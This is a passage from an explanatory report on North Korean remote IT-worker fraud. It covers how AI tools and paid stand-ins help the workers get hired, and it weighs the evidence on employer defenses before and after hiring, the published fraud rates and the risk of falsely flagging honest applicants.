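The growing use of helpers could be a result of AI. Someone has to find the helpers, schedule their interviews, keep each persona's story consistent and make sure everyone gets paid. If AI takes over much of that work, a team can run more personas and will need more helpers. AI would then expand the scheme even though the scheme still depended on people.

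Okta has the most direct evidence that AI speeds up the scheme. It tracked the online services that known facilitators and workers signed in to, and found tools that gather many phone, email and chat accounts in one place, translate conversations live and summarize them. Okta concluded that these tools appeared to be key to letting a fairly small group of facilitators arrange interviews for many personas. Other services filled in application forms, tested résumés against employers' screening software or ran practice interviews.

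Facilitators also used AI recruiting tools made for employers. Okta suspected that they were posting fake vacancies to study genuine applicants' résumés. If so, they were doing on a larger scale what Kim Ji-min, the former worker Gerut interviewed, did with ordinary job sites.

But Okta couldn't see anything beyond the login page, so its account of the facilitators' methods is an informed guess based on what each service offers. Okta also sells identity checks to the employers it was warning.

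A simple model shows when this kind of help would matter. Suppose that each job needs one identity, one hosted laptop and some of a manager's time every week. Then:

jobs a team can run = the smallest of (identities, laptops it can host, manager's hours ÷ hours per job)

In a hypothetical team, a manager works 60 hours a week and spends six on each job, so he can run ten jobs. If AI cuts the time per job to three hours, he has time for 20. But if his hosts have room for only 12 laptops, he can run only 12 jobs until he finds more hosts. AI can help with that too, by writing the recruitment posts. Whether AI adds two jobs or ten depends on how hard it is to recruit people.

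The FBI's third reason for the spread of facilitators, that they let teams hold more jobs at once, is what we would expect from this model. Fortune reported that CrowdStrike also suggested a worker using a live face swap could plausibly interview for the same vacancy several times as different people, which would improve the odds that one of them gets hired. He would still need a separate identity for each attempt.

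Chapman's network and Silverstar already coordinated large numbers of jobs and helpers, mostly before ChatGPT, which weakens this reply. If managers' time did not limit those operations, saving more of it would have added few jobs. Saving time may matter more now that raids have pushed teams to use many small farms, because someone has to recruit, instruct and pay a host for each one.

Prices could help settle the question. If AI lets teams run more personas, they should be competing for American hosts and paying them more. If AI is replacing people at interviews, a stand-in should now cost less than the $100 or more that A.P. charged in 2019.

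## Which defenses work against AI-assisted applicants

Two security companies have described in detail what happened when suspected North Korean IT workers applied to them. KnowBe4 hired one and caught him through his laptop. Nisos suspected another before interviewing him, and later pretended to hire him.

### Two cases

KnowBe4, a security training company, unknowingly hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team in 2024 and shipped him a Mac. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that staff held four video interviews with him and confirmed that he matched the photograph on his application. His background check came back clear because he was using a real American's stolen identity.

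At 9:55 p.m. on July 15, security software on the Mac began alerting KnowBe4's security team. The new hire told the team he had been following a guide to fix a slow router. He said he couldn't take a call, and then he stopped replying. The team isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alerts. KnowBe4 lost no data, and it doesn't give new employees access to its production systems.

KnowBe4 identified only one use of AI, which was to alter a stock photograph. The alteration presumably gave the picture the worker's own face so that it would match the man in the interviews, and Photoshop could have done that too. KnowBe4's security software caught him because he loaded malware, so it might well have missed a worker who simply did the job. The company concedes in *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere* that it was partly lucky.

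The infiltration of Nisos, a firm that investigates this kind of fraud for clients, began a year before Mascellino reported it in June 2026. A man who claimed to live in Florida applied to be the firm's lead AI architect. His résumé copied phrases from the job posting, and he claimed to have used some tools before they existed. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) adds that the firm found three online résumés under his name, listing two universities and many different employers.

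In the interview, the applicant kept looking away from the camera. When a question was hard to prepare for, he began with "How can I say?" while looking at another screen. The interviewers suspected that an AI tool was listening and writing his answers, so they asked how Hurricane George had affected his home. There had been no such storm that month; Nisos took the name from a 1998 storm. According to Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, he replied that his property had only had "minor rain and wind".

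The answer showed that he was lying about where he lived. It didn't prove that he was using AI, since someone bluffing without it could have said the same thing.

Nisos then made him a fake offer and shipped a laptop it could monitor. He had it sent to an address that was not on his résumé and had no connection to the real Floridian whose identity he was using. The laptop's camera showed a closet full of computers. About 20 of the 40 or so devices on the network belonged to the laptop farm, and Nisos warned companies whose machines it recognized.

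The laptop led Nisos to a cell of 22 workers. According to Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*, they sent more than 170,000 applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received 76 job offers. About 13 percent of the applications led to interviews. Nisos gives the success rate per application as 0.35 percent, but 76 offers from 170,000 applications is about 0.045 percent, or one in 2,200. The 0.35 percent figure matches the rate of offers per interview.

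On that reading, about one application in eight got past the first screening, but only one interview in 290 led to an offer. We would expect this if AI had made applications very easy to produce but helped much less in interviews. However, the figures don't show how many employers suspected fraud and how many just preferred another candidate.

### Checks before hiring

Clumsy writing is no longer a reliable sign of fraud, although in January 2025 the FBI (2025) was still telling employers to check résumés for typos. Suspiciously polished writing is no better a sign, because honest applicants use chatbots too. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) reports that 39 percent of 3,290 candidates surveyed in late 2024 had used AI in their applications, and about half of those had used it to write résumé text. The impossible dates and conflicting work histories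 that Nisos found are more useful signs, at least until North Korean workers check their résumés more carefully.

Checks for live face-swapping look for flaws in the video, so they will probably work less well as the software improves. The FBI (July 2025) suggested asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make generated video malfunction. Microsoft lists other signs, such as lips slightly out of sync with speech.

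Face-swap checks also fail completely against a paid stand-in, because they test whether software produced the face on the screen. If a team pays an American to attend in place of the person who will do the work, the face is real and the check correctly passes it. Comparing the face with an identity document doesn't help if the document belongs to the stand-in, or if the team has altered the photograph on it to match, as the cell that Nisos watched did.

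Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, reported that one in four of the applicants it linked to North Korea had used a deepfake in a live interview. By that count, a perfect deepfake detector would have missed the other three-quarters. Pindrop concedes that detecting deepfakes is no longer enough.

Employers can save images from the interview and compare them with later meetings, as the FBI advised in 2025. This catches a stand-in who appears only at the interview, but some stand-ins now attend work meetings as well.

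An unexpected question, like the one about the hurricane, tests whether someone knows the place or the work they claim to. It is easy to ask, but a stand-in who lives in Florida would pass, and an AI tool that can search the news should detect that there was no storm. An honest candidate might also go along with a confused interviewer out of politeness. A live demonstration seems harder to fake. When Nisos asked its candidate to show his earlier work on screen, he reported connection problems and ended the call, according to Nisos' *Hiring an Insider Threat…On Purpose*.

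Some interviewers ask candidates to insult Kim Jong Un. VPN Central's *North Korean IT worker exposed in interview after refusing anti-Kim remark* describes a video from April 2026 in which a candidate stalled and then left the call. The request may expose someone who fears punishment at home, but a Nigerian freelancer or an American stand-in can comply without hesitation.

A stolen identity can pass a document check because it belongs to a real person. The cell Nisos watched also fraudulently obtained driver's licenses from state agencies, and its members vouched for one another as former employers. In-person checks are harder to get around, but teams had already paid people to take drug tests for them in the Georgia case, which ended in 2022. The cell Nisos watched paid $300 for the same service. The FBI still recommended in-person drug tests and fingerprinting in July 2025, but by October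 2026 it was warning that Americans were taking the tests and giving fingerprints for the workers.

The FBI's joint alert of July 2026 also recommended in-person interviews, even though some stand-ins now meet clients in person. The advice still makes sense because AI can't attend in person, so each meeting requires a local person willing to take the risk.

### The laptop and the work

Employers can also refuse to ship laptops to unverified addresses or require new hires to collect them in person. Either rule would have hindered the Nisos candidate, but would be less effective against a facilitator who takes the job in his own name, keeps the laptop at home and splits the salary with the worker.

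New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre disclosed a case with a similar weakness, described in Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026). A worker with false papers recruited a New Zealander to receive and operate the company's laptop. The agency now urges employers to interview remote staff face to face and have them collect their equipment in person. The New Zealander could still have collected the laptop, but the company would then have met someone it could identify to the police.

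Monitoring checks who is controlling the laptop and from where. Microsoft's machine-learning system combines weak signals such as "impossible travel", when the same account signs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in that time. In April 2026, Microsoft described extending this work to hiring software, where it looks for several applicant accounts that repeat the same pattern of requests and for new hires who set up their pay from internet addresses already linked to North Korean IT workers.

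Checking a new hire's address against known laptop farms can expose a fraudulent worker quickly. The Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* describes an AI start-up that received an alert the day after a new hire began, because his address matched a laptop farm in New Mexico. This check works only if somebody has already found the farm, which is less likely now that teams spread their laptops over many homes. Amazon caught one worker without an address match, after keystroke data from his laptop showed a slight delay, according to HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025).

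Honest employees also travel, use private networks and install remote-control software. Microsoft warns that unrelated activity can trigger its alerts and that legitimate applicants make the same requests to hiring software. Some fraudulent workers control laptops through attached hardware, which corporate security software has trouble detecting.

### Account bans

Bans by email and AI companies, such as Microsoft's suspension of 3,000 email accounts, take away the workers' tools but don't check anyone's identity. The FBI reports that workers change bank accounts, street addresses and social media accounts unusually often because of bans and other disruptions. Bans therefore slow the workers down without stopping them, and employers can watch for the frequent changes.

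A ban by an AI company is probably easier to get around, since a worker banned from Claude can switch to another model or have a facilitator buy access. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic reported how long its bans delayed workers.

### Before or after hiring?

Security companies tend to recommend the kind of defense they sell. Nisos sells employment screening and argues that employers must verify the person behind the documents before hiring. Microsoft advises vetting too, but most of its detailed guidance concerns activity that its own products can detect. The New Zealand agency, which sells neither screening nor monitoring, also stresses meeting people before they start work.

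The best argument for catching these workers before hiring them is that catching them later often doesn't prevent the harm. The FBI says that they "almost always" take data, because most of them have to record their screens to show their managers their day's work. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a legal alert for employers, points out that an employer may also have broken sanctions law by paying a North Korean, even unknowingly.

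Employers have far fewer people to check when they monitor new hires than when they screen applicants, since one vacancy can attract hundreds of applications. Monitoring also checks the person doing the work, who may not be the person who was interviewed. That makes it the better defense against stand-ins, provided that new hires have little access while the employer watches. KnowBe4 both monitored new hires and limited their access, which is a large part of why its hiring mistake did so little harm.

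In its October 2026 notice, the FBI recommends "identity in depth" rather than a choice between the two. Under this approach, employers combine many weak signals and keep verifying identity throughout a worker's employment. An odd delivery address or a remote-control program may be innocent alone, but several such signs together justify a closer look. The FBI says no single indicator is reliable, which is consistent with how each check above has failed.

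### How many applicants are fake?

How strict these checks should be depends partly on how many applicants are fraudulent, and most of the widely quoted figures come from companies with a commercial interest. These include Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Fortune (2025) reports a survey by Resume Genius, a career platform, and an early count by Pindrop. Pindrop's *Inside the DPRK Threat* cites Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the insider-risk firm DTEX.

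| Claim | Basis | About North Koreans? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028 (Gartner) | Forecast in a press release that gives no method | No | Sells research, including a report on identity verification for hiring |
| About 100 of 827 applicants used fake identities (Pindrop, in Fortune) | One developer vacancy at Pindrop | No | Sells deepfake detection |
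| One in 343 applicants had North Korean links, rising to one in 47 in 2026 (Pindrop) | Pindrop's analyses of applicants | Yes, judged by indicators | Sells deepfake detection |
| 17 percent of hiring managers have met deepfake candidates (Resume Genius, in Fortune) | Survey, March 2025 | No | Runs a career platform |
| 18 of 20 mid-size companies had North Korean workers (Barnhart, in Pindrop) | Companies that Barnhart sampled | Yes | Works for an insider-risk firm |

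Some sources have overstated Gartner's forecast that one in four profiles will be fake. Personnel Today wrote that Gartner "found" this, which presents the forecast as a measurement. The New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* gives the figure as one in four applicants, which is a different claim because one person can create many profiles. The 22 people in the cell Nisos watched sent 170,000 applications, so a very small number of fraudsters could account for a large share of fake ones. Gartner also asked 3,000 candidates about interview fraud, and 6 percent admitted to impersonating someone or having someone impersonate them, though most of those were presumably ordinary cheats.

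Pindrop says its rates are its own observations, not measurements of the industry. At a rate of one applicant with North Korean links in every 343, it would need about 13,700 applicants to find 40, so its claim that one in four linked applicants used a deepfake may rest on only a few people. The rise to one in 47 could reflect more North Korean applicants, better detection or a looser standard, since Pindrop says only that the later group showed indicators of "potential" links.

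Amazon, which has less of a stake in selling hiring checks, also reports a rise in attempts, by an average of 27 percent a quarter in 2025. It blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants between April 2024 and December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon* describes an AI model that looks for links to nearly 200 high-risk institutions and for inconsistencies in applications, and people check what it flags. But employers rarely learn whether an applicant they rejected was really North Korean.

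Employers also don't know how many North Korean workers they missed. In Rubrik (2026), a security vendor's blog, Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant doubts that any Fortune 500 security chief knows whether their company has hired one. He suspects that those who found none had not looked hard enough, which may be right but is impossible to disprove.

### The cost to honest applicants

The evidence for all these defenses consists of case reports and companies' counts of what they caught. No one has published measurements of what share of North Korean workers any of them detects or how many honest people it wrongly flags. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an "unusually high" risk of harming legitimate employees and shutting out qualified applicants.

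Suppose a check catches 90 percent of North Korean applicants and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest ones. At Pindrop's earlier rate of one in 343, 10,000 applicants would include about 29 North Koreans. The check would catch about 26 of them but also flag about 200 honest people. If the employer acted only when two such checks both flagged an applicant, and the checks' mistakes were unrelated, it would catch about 24 North Koreans and flag about four honest people.

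Using several identity checks together, or identity in depth, can help, but the checks' mistakes will often be related. For example, a recent immigrant may look suspicious because of a new phone number, little online history and a temporary address, all of which may simply result from the move. Lists of banned names are even cruder. The FBI warns that such lists can block qualified applicants and hurt the people whose identities the workers stole.

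American law limits how employers can screen for these applicants. Welling and colleagues advise applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles and relying on evidence such as mismatched documents, never on accent or surname. An interviewer who asks the Kim Jong Un question only of candidates who look Korean risks a discrimination lawsuit.

The FBI's October notice suggests that requiring a U.S. passport or several forms of identification can make things harder for North Korean IT workers. But Welling and colleagues warn employers not to demand specific documents, or more than the law requires, when they verify someone's right to work. An employer who followed the FBI's suggestion at that stage could break federal law.

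Employers could test these defenses by paying testers to apply for jobs under agreed false identities, some using AI tools and others using stand-ins. Many employers already pay testers to try to break into their networks. Counting how many testers each check stopped, and how many genuine applicants it flagged, would give the first real error rates for any of these defenses.
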